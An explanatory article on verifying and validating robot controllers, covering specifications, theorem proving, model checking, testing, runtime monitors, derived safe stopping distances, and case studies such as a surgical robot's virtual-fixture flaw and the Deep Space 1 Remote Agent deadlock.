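# Verifying and validating robot control architectures: which control technologies can be shown to work before deployment

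## What it means to demonstrate that a robot controller works

A robot's controller is the software, and sometimes the circuitry, that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors. It can be anything from a one-line formula to a neural network with billions of parameters, and the choice largely determines how much anyone can show about the robot's behaviour before deployment. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) ask for "justified confidence" in any autonomous system given a safety-critical role. The evidence needed to justify that confidence depends on the robot and on the claim being made about it.

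A wheeled robot has to carry a parcel across a room to the far door without hitting anyone, and its software is divided into layers. Sensing turns raw readings, such as those from a laser scanner, into an estimate of where the robot is and what is around it. Planning uses that estimate to choose a route to the door. Task execution makes the robot follow the route and wait if someone is in the way, and it requests a new route if the wait lasts too long. Feedback control, the fastest layer, compares the robot's actual position with its place on the route many times a second and corrects the wheel speeds. A small, separate safety monitor runs alongside these layers. It checks the robot's state or the main controller's commands and can override those commands. The robot's control architecture is this division of control into parts, together with the rules for how the parts pass information and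 authority to each other. The closed loop is the controller, the robot's body and the surroundings that its actions change, taken together.

Nav2, an open-source navigation package that more than 300 companies use, according to its developers, has nearly this layout. Separate programs handle planning and control, and a behaviour tree, a branching structure that determines which action to try next, coordinates them. Nav2's documentation describes its safety layer, the *Collision Monitor*, which sits between the controller and the wheels and gets the scanner's data without going through the planner. If more than a set number of scanner points fall inside a zone around the robot, the monitor slows or stops it.

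### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification and the system meet the real need in the setting where the system will be used. In its guidance for engineers, NASA writes that verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation whether "the right product was done".

A specification states precisely what the system must always or never do. For the parcel robot, it might include "never drive into a person who is standing still", which computer scientists call a safety property because it rules something out. It might also include "eventually reach the door", which is a liveness property. The specification needs both, because a robot could satisfy the safety property by never leaving its charging dock.

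A robot controller can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second and brakes as soon as a person is within 40 centimetres. The engineers' model of the floor assumes that the tyres can slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 25 centimetres, so the robot stops with 15 centimetres to spare, ignoring reaction time. If someone then waxes the floor and the tyres provide only half that deceleration, the robot needs 50 centimetres to stop and reaches the person at about 0.45 metres per second. The algebra in the proof is correct, so rechecking it would not reveal the error in the model of the floor.

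In July 2017 a Knightscope K5 security robot fell into a fountain in Washington, DC. The manufacturer said the robot had skidded on loose brick, an uneven surface that its algorithm had failed to detect, according to *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself* (Keating, 2017). That case involved no formal proof, but the same piece was missing. To prevent such failures, NASA recommends working out with users how and where they will operate the product before the design is fixed, which for the parcel robot would include talking to the cleaners.

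### Kinds of evidence

Formal verification is mathematical proof, by hand or machine, that a model of the system meets its specification. One form is theorem proving, in which a person and a program together build a chain of logical steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion. It suits systems with infinitely many states, such as anything that moves through continuous space.

Ishii (2026) gives a small example in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*. A particle starts at the point (1, 0) and circles the origin according to the equations x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy, where x′ and y′ are the rates at which its coordinates change. The controller may set u to zero or any negative value, and may change it at every step. The claim is that the particle never leaves the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Its squared distance from the origin,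 x² + y², changes at the rate 2xx′ + 2yy′. Substituting the two equations gives 2u(x² + y²), which cannot be positive because u is never positive. The distance therefore starts at 1 and never grows. This proof holds for every position, every moment and every choice the controller can make, which no number of test runs could establish.

Proofs about robots rely on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that neither the controller's decisions nor the resulting motion can make false. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground robot would not collide with stationary or moving obstacles. The proving software carried out 85% of the steps automatically. The guarantee covers every run that the model allows, but it depends on the accuracy of the equations of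 motion and of whatever the model includes about sensors and obstacles, and on the real program behaving like the one in the model. Theorem proving also takes skill, and roboticists rarely use it, which Luckcuck and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the tools.

Model checking automatically examines every reachable state of a model for a violation of a property. The parcel robot's task layer, for example, has modes such as "driving" and "waiting" and flags such as "person near". The tool begins at the starting state, works out every state that could come next, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. If it finds a state that breaks the rule, it can typically print the steps that led there, and an engineer can replay them. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers and found model checking in 130 of them,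 compared with 24 that checked running systems and 18 that used theorem proving. Its popularity makes sense because the search needs no human guidance and engineers can explain it to customers.

The search can use a lot of memory. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a model of a domestic assistant robot for which each safety property took about 10 gigabytes to check. Before the search can run, someone also has to make the model finite, usually by replacing the continuous room with a grid or a few flags. If the real scanner raises the "person near" flag half a second late and the model omits that delay, the result does not apply to the robot.

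Testing runs the controller itself, so it needs no model of the controller. When the possible inputs are few, engineers can try them all, which is conclusive for a controller whose output depends only on its current input. Otherwise they try a sample. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969 that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A sample with no failures supports only a statistical claim, which can require a very large number of runs and depends on the sample resembling real use. Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* that nobody can repeat a physical test exactly, because the battery, the wear on the robot or the surroundings will have changed. Simulated tests are repeatable, and a large computer can run billions of variations, but the simulator is itself a model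 that may be wrong.

During a runtime check, a monitor compares events with a rule while the robot is working. It reports a violation or, in some designs, blocks the offending command. Monitoring alone establishes nothing in advance about the main controller, but an engineer can show beforehand that the monitor will react correctly, provided that its sensors work and there is still time to act.

A runtime check can also test the assumptions behind a proof. Ishii used one this way on Autoware, an open-source driving system, but covered only the part of the control layer that steers the car along a planned path. Ishii first proved that, in a simplified model, the car stays within a margin of the arc leading to its next target point and has roughly the right speed if it gets there. A second theorem showed that some sequence of commands brings the car to the target, but not that Autoware will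 issue those commands. Ishii then recorded the actual Autoware code driving in two simulators, cut the recordings into thousands of short windows, and checked each window against the model's assumptions.

With margins of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the code met all the assumptions and reached the target in 83.9% of windows in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one. It never met the assumptions and missed the target. This is good evidence that the model is sound where it applies, but the assumptions failed in about one window in six in the simpler simulator and more than one in five in the more detailed one. Tightening the position margin to 5 centimetres cut the success rate in the more detailed simulator to 43.7%. More proofs about robots should report how often their assumptions hold, as very few do now.

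None of these methods covers a whole robot on its own, and engineers have not agreed on how to combine them. The engineering body IEEE has been writing P2817, a guide to verifying autonomous systems, which it says is meant to let users define a process for their own system. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) reported in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* in June that the draft was nearing completion after six years.

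### Six properties that make a mechanism demonstrable

How far any of this gets depends on the mechanism inside the controller, and six properties matter most.

Engineers must first be able to specify what the controller should do. "Never drive into a standing person" is fairly easy to express as distances and speeds. Fisher and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a robot inspecting barrels of nuclear waste notices liquid moving towards it. The robot must decide whether to analyse the liquid, move away or carry on, and whom to tell. A competent human inspector would normally decide on the spot, but Fisher and colleagues argue that engineers cannot encode all such decisions beforehand. Without a written requirement, there is nothing to prove, and a test can only record whether observers were satisfied with the robot's behaviour.

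The state space, meaning the set of all situations that the system or its model can be in, and the set of possible inputs should each be small or have a structure that a proof can use. Each extra bit of state or input information doubles the size of the corresponding set.

| What the controller reads at one moment | Bits | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 yes/no flags | 20 | 1,048,576 |
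| 11 range readings of 8 bits each | 88 | about 3 × 10^26 |
| 360 range readings of 8 bits each | 2,880 | about 10^867 |
| One 640 × 480 colour image, 8 bits per colour | 7,372,800 | a number with about 2.2 million digits |

A computer making a thousand checks a second can get through all the flag settings in under 18 minutes, but checking every combination of the eleven range readings would take about ten billion years, even at a billion checks a second. A scan of 360 points is also an ordinary input. Nav2 uses scans of that size to time its collision monitor, which processes each one in under 5 milliseconds. Ruling out a bad response to every possible input therefore takes far more computation than responding to one.

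A controller with a very large input space can still be verified if its structure is simple. Consider the rule "if any of the eleven readings is below 40, command zero speed". It has the same 3 × 10^26 inputs, yet the proof that the robot never gets a command to move with a reading below 40 takes one line, because the rule treats every such input alike. Ishii's particle had infinitely many positions and needed only a little algebra. A neural network fed the same eleven numbers seldom sorts its inputs into such convenient groups. The research reflects this difficulty. Azaiez and colleagues found only 31 papers out of 181 that applied formal methods to a robot with a neural network or similar component, and at most six in any one year.

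If a controller always gives the same output for the same input, one test of that input is enough. A controller that draws random numbers, or whose programs compete for processor time, can pass a test once and fail it the next time with identical readings, so engineers have to repeat the test many times and estimate the probability that the controller will pass. Memory also complicates testing. A controller with memory may be entirely predictable, but its input includes everything it has received since it was switched on.

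Checking a controller takes far less work when engineers can check its components separately. Two components with 1,000 states each need 2,000 checks if checked separately and up to a million if checked together. Fisher and colleagues expect the depth of checking to be limited when a single neural network runs the sensors, motion and communications, because engineers have to treat it as one large component.

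The deployed controller may also differ from the one that was checked. Programmers make mistakes when they turn a model into code, companies ship updates, and some controllers keep learning after delivery. The French robotics laboratory LAAS has gone unusually far in closing this gap. Its tools generate both the running software and the formal model from one description. LAAS's *Decisional Architectures* reports experiments in which an engine executed the formal model itself on board a drone and controlled the drone at 10,000 cycles a second. Engineers can give the same model to a model checker, so they don't have to translate it by hand and risk introducing errors.

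Last, the model of the world has to be accurate, and the choice of controller helps least with this requirement. Fisher and colleagues note that for distant or hazardous places, engineers may not even know how wrong their models are. Adding detail makes a model more faithful but can also make it too big to check. Engineers can instead change the world to fit the model. A factory owner can fence off the robot's area, level the floor and keep it unwaxed. There is less freedom to make such changes in a hospital, and hardly any in a family home.

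How easily a controller can be shown to work therefore depends on the property being checked and the operating environment. Suppose a neural network sets the parcel robot's wheel speeds from camera images, and a limiter after the network caps every command at 0.5 metres per second. Proving that no command exceeds the cap is trivial, whatever the network does. Proving that the robot never drives into a standing person is very hard if it depends on how the network interprets the images. It is much easier if a laser scanner and a stopping rule can override the network, and the floor's grip has been measured. If the requirement is "be helpful", none of these methods can be applied, because it doesn't specify what the robot must always or never do.

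## Feedback controllers and stopping distances

The parcel robot's feedback controller keeps correcting the difference between where the robot is and where it should be. Suppose the robot is pulling up to a mark by the far door. Let x be its position relative to the mark and v its velocity. A common control law sets the acceleration to −kx − cv, where k and c are positive numbers that an engineer chooses. The term −kx pulls the robot towards the mark like a spring, and −cv damps the motion so the robot doesn't keep rocking back and forth. This is called a PD (proportional-derivative) controller. Adding a term for error accumulated over time makes it a PID controller, the kind that controlled the car's speed in Ishii's Autoware experiments.

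Controllers like this are the easiest part of a robot to prove things about. The state is two numbers, and the control law is one line of algebra whose parameters stay fixed after delivery. Mechanics gives the rest of the closed loop, in which x changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −kx − cv. If those equations are right, they and the starting state determine everything the robot will do.

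### Lyapunov functions and invariants

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system is stable without having to solve its equations. An engineer looks for a function L of the state that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere around it, and never increases as the system moves. If such a function exists, a system that starts near the resting point stays near it, like a marble released near the bottom of a bowl. If L also falls whenever the system is away from the resting point, the system converges to it.

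For the PD controller, L = kx²/2 + v²/2 works. Its rate of change is kxv + v(−kx − cv) = −cv², which is never positive. But that rate is zero whenever the robot stands still, so the argument doesn't rule out a robot that stops short of the mark. LaSalle's principle, a later refinement, lets the engineer discard any state that the system would leave at once. A robot standing still short of the mark has an acceleration of −kx, so it moves off again.

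*Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) reports a machine-checked argument of this kind for the component that estimates how far a humanoid robot is leaning. The proof required building much of the underlying theory of differential equations in Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. It shows that, from a specified set of starting conditions, the estimator's error converges to one of two resting points. Only one of these can be zero error, so ruling out the other takes further argument.

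A stable controller can still cause a collision. A PD controller, for example, can overshoot its target before settling, and the robot could hit someone standing just past it. To show that a robot is safe, engineers use an invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start, stays true, and guarantees that the robot is safe whenever it holds.

A robot heading for a wall can stop in time if d > v²/2b, where d is its distance from the wall, v is its speed and b is the deceleration its brakes can provide. This condition is an invariant during braking. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the braking distance v²/2b shrinks at the rate 2vb/2b, which is also v. The gap between them therefore stays the same until the robot stops, with some distance left. The safety requirement, d > 0, is not an invariant, because a robot 5 centimetres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second satisfies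 it but is about to crash.

Checking an invariant is largely mechanical, but a person usually has to find it. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) adds proof rules for showing that a controller can keep the state inside a given safe set. The rules reduce this question to an inequality about a rate of change. They include as a special case control barrier functions, which engineers also use to filter the commands of unverified controllers. The rules aren't yet part of KeYmaera X, the theorem prover they were designed for.

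### Deriving a safe distance

The braking argument leaves out the time between decisions. If a controller lets the robot speed up, no new command arrives until the next cycle, and by then the robot is both closer to the obstacle and faster. Let A be the greatest acceleration and e the longest time between decisions. In the worst case the robot accelerates at A for the whole cycle, covering ev + Ae²/2 and reaching a speed of v + Ae. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + Ae)²/2b. Adding the two distances and collecting terms gives the condition under which the robot may accelerate:

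d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev)

The term v²/2b is the braking distance from the present speed, and the terms after it give the extra distance needed if the robot accelerates for one more cycle. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second that can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, brake at 2, and decide every 0.1 seconds, the braking distance is 0.25 metres and the extra cycle adds 0.16, so it needs 0.41 metres to accelerate safely. If it has less than that, it brakes, which is safe because the invariant ensures it still has room to stop.

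Now let the obstacle be a person walking towards the robot at speed V. The robot takes e + (v + Ae)/b seconds to stop, and the person covers V times that distance in the meantime. The condition becomes:

d > v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + e(v + V))

With the same robot and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second, the distance is 1.38 metres. The robot needs 0.65 seconds to stop, and the person's walking accounts for nearly a metre of the total. The cycle time e has to include everything that delays a response, such as messages between the robot's programs.

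Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published rule for following distances between cars, has the same form. *Hermes Seal* (2026) gives the example of a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.75 for asphalt. The car travels 13.41 metres before it reacts and 12.22 metres while braking. Friction changes with the weather, and halving it would double the braking distance.

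### Machine-checked proofs for ground robots

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves both distance rules with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. Both provers handle systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. On each pass through the model's loop, the robot may always brake, and it may stay put if it has stopped. It may accelerate and choose a new curve only if the distance rule holds for every obstacle. The robot then follows its curve until the next decision, while obstacles move in any direction at any speed up to V. The proof covers every sequence of these choices, however long.

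Because the model leaves the choice of curve open, the theorem applies to any controller that follows the rule. Engineers can therefore replace the route planner or retune the steering without a new proof. Ishii took the same approach with Autoware. The proof covered any acceleration that passed certain distance and speed tests, so it didn't depend on the filtering or other details inside the PID code.

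"Never collide" turned out to need several definitions, since no robot can prevent a collision with someone determined to run into it.

| Property | What the robot guarantees | What engineers must know about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They don't move |
| Passive safety | It is never moving when a collision happens | Their top speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also stops with enough room for the obstacle to stop | Their top speed, braking power and reaction time |
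| Passive orientation safety | It avoids hitting what it can see, and can stop before leaving the area it has seen | Their top speed; those out of view must keep clear |

Passive safety is a weak guarantee, because a robot that stops directly in front of a moving forklift satisfies it. Passive friendly safety adds the obstacle's stopping distance to the required distance. If the walker in the example takes a second to react and then slows at 2 metres per second squared, the required distance grows from 1.38 to about 3.4 metres.

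Keeping such distances forces a robot to drive more slowly. Mitsch and colleagues calculated how fast a robot could go if it accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared and makes a decision every 0.05 seconds. In a corridor with 1.25 metres of clearance, it could drive at 1.48 metres per second past fixed obstacles, but only at 0.77 if obstacles might approach at 1 metre per second. In a doorway with 0.25 metres of clearance, the limits were 0.61 and about 0.1 metres per second.

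Some of that caution comes from the proof technique. The basic rule treats a robot on a curve as if it might go straight in any direction. In one of the paper's examples, a robot drives at 4 metres per second round a circle 2 metres in circumference. With a one-second cycle, the basic rule requires at least 4 metres of clearance, although the robot never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it began. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved another version that uses the obstacle's distance from the arc.

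They also proved that a robot obeying the rules can reach a waypoint on a straight lane, and that it can cross an intersection if the crossing obstacle never drops below a minimum speed. Without that condition the second claim would be false, because an obstacle could stop in the intersection and never leave.

The software did most of the steps in these proofs, but people had to supply the invariants and simplify much of the arithmetic. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes the work in more detail for a different theorem, about keeping to a planned path and its speed limits. The safety proof took 279 human interactions and 53,883 automatic steps. Proving that the robot could also reach its waypoint took 589 interactions and 225,607 steps. Once finished, the two proofs ran again in 23 and 73 seconds. The human effort is modest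 for a result about a whole class of vehicles, but each interaction needs somebody who understands the logic.

The assumptions about sensing are strong. Bohrer and colleagues assumed perfect sensing in their formal guarantee. The basic models of Mitsch and colleagues give the robot its exact position and speed and the obstacle's exact position. Later models in the same paper allow bounded errors in the robot's own position and speed, but the researchers leave errors in measured distance to future work. All their models also assume that the sensors report every obstacle in view. None of these theorems therefore covers a glass door that the laser scanner misses, whatever the stopping distance.

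### A flaw in a surgical robot

The proofs for these ground robots succeeded. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) learned more from a proof that failed. The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins, analysed a research robot for surgery at the base of the skull, where eye sockets, ear canals, major arteries and nerves lie close together (*Finding and Fixing Software Bugs in Surgical Robots*, Medical Design Briefs).

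The surgeon holds the tool, which is attached to the robot. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted space with flat boundaries called virtual fixtures. The tool moves freely in the middle, meets growing resistance near a boundary, and should stop at the boundary. Earlier researchers had tested the system on a cadaver. Their first algorithm slowed all movement near a boundary, including movement away from it, so the designers wrote a new one that reduced only the part of the velocity directed toward the boundary. With several boundaries, it corrected for them one after another. The designers had noticed an irregularity where boundaries met at acute angles, but weren't sure what effect it had in practice.

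Kouskoulas and colleagues first found a timing problem. The equations described a robot that reacts instantly, but the real one could take 18.2 milliseconds to respond, during which a fast enough tool could cross the whole zone of resistance. The team redesigned the algorithm to predict the tool's path over the next cycle and proved the new version safe for a single boundary. When they tried to extend the proof to several boundaries, they found a counterexample.

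Correcting the tool's movement for one boundary can send it through another. For example, the permitted space might be a wedge between a floor and a wall that leans over it at 45 degrees. The tool is touching the floor, and the surgeon pushes it down at 10 millimetres per second and towards the narrow end of the wedge at 5. The correction for the floor removes the downward movement. The remaining movement is partly towards the leaning wall, so the next correction removes that part. The tool then moves at 2.5 millimetres per second towards the narrow end and 2.5 downward, through the floor.

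The repair was to multiply the tool's whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1, which slows the tool without changing its direction. If a movement stays inside a boundary, a shorter movement in the same direction does too, so the correction for one boundary can't undo the correction for another. The disadvantage is that a surgeon pressing towards a boundary also feels resistance to sideways movement.

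The team then proved the repaired algorithm safe for any number of flat boundaries at any angles, in a proof with 140 main cases and 156,024 steps. The proof assumes a simplified relation between the surgeon's force and the tool's speed, and it doesn't cover the program running on the robot. Even so, I'd be surprised if cadaver tests had reliably revealed the original flaw, because it appears only when the tool is in a particular corner and moving in a particular direction.

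### Where the equations and the robot differ

A wrong parameter can invalidate any of these results. One remedy is to prove the rule with a margin for error. Mitsch and colleagues did this for errors in position, speed and braking power, and their formulas give these distances for the robot in the running example:

| What the robot must allow for | Fixed obstacle | Person approaching at 1.5 m/s |
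|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.41 m | 1.38 m |
| Its position may be off by 0.1 m | 0.51 m | 1.48 m |
| Its speed may be off by 0.1 m/s | 0.48 m | 1.53 m |
| The floor may halve its braking | 0.71 m | 2.51 m |

The slippery floor requires a much larger safety margin than the sensor errors do. A margin protects only up to the chosen bound, so someone still has to measure the floor. A robot that always plans for the worst floor will also be slow on one with good grip.

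*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tightens the bounds during use, which shortens the stopping distance the controller must allow for. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The controller relies only on the braking that its current bounds guarantee. Suppose the strongest braking command is 2 metres per second squared, θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.2. The guaranteed deceleration is then 0.8 metres per second squared, and a stop from 1 metre per second takes up to 0.63 metres. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.9 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.05, the maximum distance falls to 0.29 metres.

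The proof holds for all values of the bounds, so nobody has to repeat it when the bounds change. But the measurements are noisy, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic. In this example, it also depends on θ and φ staying constant. If cleaners waxed the floor overnight, a guarantee based on yesterday's measurements would be too strong.

The ground-robot models assume that the vehicle follows its chosen arc, but it may not if its wheels slip. Engineers can check this assumption while the robot is running. Bohrer and colleagues generated a monitor that compares successive sensor readings with the motion the model allows, and tested it on a simulated car with a position tolerance of 1 metre. The best controller failed this check 4% of the time on a slow course with tight turns, and 66% of the time on a fast course with wide curves, at about 29 metres per second. The car committed no safety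 violations, but during those failures it was braking without the full guarantee. The theorem therefore applied only about a third of the time on the fast course, and most of the evidence for safety there came from the simulation.

Robots with many joints are even harder to verify. A humanoid with 30 joints has 60 numbers for their angles and speeds alone, and the equations link them all. When a foot lands, its speed drops almost instantly and a different set of equations applies. Ten possible contact points give 1,024 combinations of touching and not touching. The surgical proof gives some idea of how quickly the work can grow, since a laptop took about two minutes to check the two-dimensional version and 70 minutes to check the three-dimensional one.

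Even a rigid robot needs more care if it isn't round, because whether it fits through a gap depends on which way it is facing. *Planning to Stop* (2026) certifies stopping manoeuvres for such robots and lists six assumptions behind its guarantee. It assumes, among other things, that the real tracking errors, delays and braking stay within stated bounds, and that the map of occupied space remains valid until the robot has stopped. Other papers should include such a list, since a test engineer can check it item by item.

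Even without programming mistakes, code differs from the equations it implements, because a proof uses exact real numbers and a computer rounds them. VeriPhy, the tool that Bohrer and colleagues used, addresses this by generating the monitor's machine code from the proved model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the process as a chain of proofs that ends in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The main controller can remain unverified, because the generated code checks its commands and makes the robot brake instead when necessary.

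*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) takes a more direct route by joining a proof about a Java controller to a proof about the vehicle's motion. In its case study, the program stores distances and speeds rounded to hundredths, and the combined proof accounts for the rounding. The invariant is again that the vehicle can stop before it reaches the obstacle.

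## State machines, behaviour trees, planners and rule-based agents

The planning and task layers choose the mark where the parcel robot should stop, and a feedback controller can stop it there. The task layer has only a few options at any moment, so engineers can describe it with a finite number of states and have a model checker search them all.

### Four ways to choose the next action

A finite state machine is a set of modes with rules for moving between them. The parcel robot might stay in "driving" until the "person near" flag comes on, which moves it to "waiting". From there it returns to "driving" when the flag goes off, or moves to "replanning" after 20 seconds. An engineer can draw this on one page, but the drawing gets crowded as the robot gains modes, because any mode may need a transition to any other. Five modes allow up to 20 transitions, and twenty allow up to 380.

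A behaviour tree replaces most of those transitions with an order of priority. Its leaves test conditions or carry out actions, and the nodes above them determine which leaf runs. The program sends a signal called a tick to the root of the tree many times a second. Each node that the tick reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running" to the node above it. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main kinds of interior node, which both run their children from left to right. A sequence stops at the first child that doesn't succeed, while a fallback, or selector, stops at the first that doesn't fail.

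Suppose the root of the parcel robot's tree is a fallback with three children:

1. a sequence of the condition "battery low?" and the action "drive to the dock"
2. a sequence of the condition "person near?" and the action "stop and wait"
3. the action "follow the route"

With a full battery and a clear floor, "battery low?" and then "person near?" fail, so their sequences fail and the tick reaches "follow the route", which returns "running". If someone steps in front of the robot, "person near?" succeeds on the next tick and "stop and wait" returns "running". The tick never reaches "follow the route", so the robot stops. An engineer who wants the robot to check for a blocked wheel first can add one branch on the left.

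With a planner, the engineer lists the available actions with their preconditions and effects, rather than specifying what to do in each situation. Pressing a door button, for example, might have the precondition that the robot is at the door with an empty gripper, and the effect that the door opens. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal.

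A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs, goals and plans explicitly. A belief is a statement, such as "the door is open", that may be false. Each plan is a rule that gives the steps to take when the agent has a certain goal and certain beliefs.

### Two modules that share an arm

Suppose the parcel robot also has an arm. Two modules that run at the same time need it, the loader to lift parcels and the door module to press door buttons. A shared flag records whether the arm is free or busy. Each module starts out idle. When it needs the arm, it reads the flag, and if the flag is "free" the module becomes "cleared". Its next step is to set the flag to "busy" and start using the arm. When it finishes, it sets the flag to "free" and becomes idle again. With three states for each module and two for the flag, the model has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations.

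Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "at some moment from now on". The rule that the two modules must never use the arm together is:

□ ¬(loader using ∧ door module using)

The model checker starts with both modules idle and follows every possible order of steps. It reaches 13 of the 18 combinations, and one of them breaks the rule. The checker then prints a sequence of steps that leads there, which engineers call a counterexample:

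| Step | What happens | Loader | Door module | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | idle | idle | free |
| 1 | The loader reads the flag | cleared | idle | free |
| 2 | The door module reads the flag | cleared | cleared | free |
| 3 | The loader takes the arm | using | cleared | busy |
| 4 | The door module takes the arm | using | using | busy |

Each module works correctly by itself. The fault is a race condition, meaning the outcome depends on the exact timing of the two modules. It appears only if one module reads the flag when the other has read it but not yet changed it. That gap may last a few microseconds, so the robot could pass thousands of tests without showing the fault.

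The repair makes reading and setting the flag a single step, called a critical section, that no other module can interrupt. The "cleared" state disappears, and the checker now finds only three reachable states: the arm is free, the loader has it, or the door module has it. The rule holds in all three.

The repaired design could still leave one module without the arm forever. To check for this, engineers can add a "waiting" state to each module and a liveness requirement:

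□ (door module waiting → ◇ door module using)

The model now has eight reachable states, and the requirement fails. In the counterexample, the loader repeatedly releases the arm and reclaims it before the door module can act. A queue for the arm removes this loop, provided that each module eventually releases the arm.

A small change in a property's wording can change whether it is true. Serbinowska and colleagues give the example of a drone that moves at random on a 20 by 20 grid. The drone can always still reach its goal, because some series of moves leads there from every square, but it will not always eventually do so, because it might shuttle north and south forever. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses properties of every run, while computation tree logic (CTL) can also express that a suitable run exists. Ishii's theorem that some commands would bring the car to its target was of this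 weaker kind, a claim that a suitable run exists.

### The Remote Agent

NASA found the same kind of gap between checking and acting in the Remote Agent, an autonomous controller that flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999. The Remote Agent had a planner, a component that diagnosed failures, and an executive that carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied a model checker called SPIN to the core of the executive in 1997 (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*).

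Tasks in the executive lock the conditions they depend on, such as "the camera is on". A background program compares the locks with the actual state of the spacecraft. If a locked condition stops being true, every task that relies on it must stop:

□ (condition broken → ◇ tasks informed)

SPIN found a run that violated this. The background program checks for changes and, if it finds none, pauses until the next signal. If a condition breaks between the check and the pause, the signal comes too early to wake the program, and the tasks carry on. Havelund and colleagues proposed putting the check and the pause in a critical section.

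They found five errors, four of them concurrency errors and one that only wasted computation. The executive's programmers thought that testing would probably have missed them. The models had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and the longest search took 20 seconds and 7 megabytes of memory. Most of the effort went into modelling. It took about 12 person-weeks to turn 3,000 lines of LISP into a 500-line model, and another week to check it.

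On 17 May 1999 the Remote Agent took control of the probe. The next morning, with 70% of the experiment's objectives complete, the executive stopped responding. Two of its tasks were in deadlock, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was another check followed by an unprotected pause, in code that programmers had written after the 1997 analysis. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had not triggered the deadlock. The flight team found the cause that day and completed the remaining objectives that Friday.

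Colleagues at NASA Ames then tried to find the error with a model checker over a weekend, without help from the flight team. One group picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code. A second group, which didn't know where the suspected error was, modelled the code and used the checker to find the deadlock by Sunday. The trial wasn't fully blind, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, but it shows how quickly a model checker can confirm a suspicion once people know roughly where to look.

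Over 18 months, testing exposed between 100 and 200 bugs in the Remote Agent, many more than SPIN did. Model checking was valuable for the few errors that depended on unlikely timing. Nobody extended the 1997 analysis to the new code, because it was meant to evaluate the technique and the group had no resources for a full verification. A project that relies on model checking has to set aside resources to repeat it whenever the code changes.

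### State explosion

The Remote Agent models were small because Havelund and colleagues left most of the program out. Without such cuts, the number of states multiplies with every module. The following figures extend the first version of the arm example, in which each module has three states and all of them share one flag:

| Modules | Combinations | Time to examine them at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
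| 2 | 18 | less than a millisecond |
| 10 | 118,098 | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | about 7 billion | about 2 hours |
| 30 | about 4 × 10^14 | about 13 years |

This growth is called state explosion. Real modules have far more than three states, since a single 8-bit counter multiplies the total by 256.

One remedy is abstraction, which replaces detailed data with something coarser, such as a yes/no flag in place of a distance. An abstraction is sound if the model can do everything the real program can do. A sound abstraction can't hide a violation, but it may cause false alarms by allowing behaviour that the program would never show. Havelund and colleagues made most of their 1997 abstractions by hand and without proof. All the errors they found in the model were also in the program, but the program could have had others that the model left out.

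They later built a tool that produces sound abstractions of Java programs. The code behind the deadlock used counters that could grow without limit, and the tool replaced them with true/false conditions such as "the task's count equals the event's count". When the event's count goes up by one, an equality that was true becomes false. If it was already false, the tool may be unable to determine whether it has become true, so the model allows both possibilities. The user still has to choose useful conditions, because poor choices produce a model too vague to prove anything.

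Good design can help even more than abstraction. In the repaired arm example, at most one module can use the arm at a time. If each module is either idle or using the arm, twenty modules have only 21 reachable states. In *A Formal Object-Oriented Analysis for Software Reliability*, Sharygina, Browne and Kurshan applied this idea by redesigning a control subsystem from NASA robot software so that a model checker could handle it.

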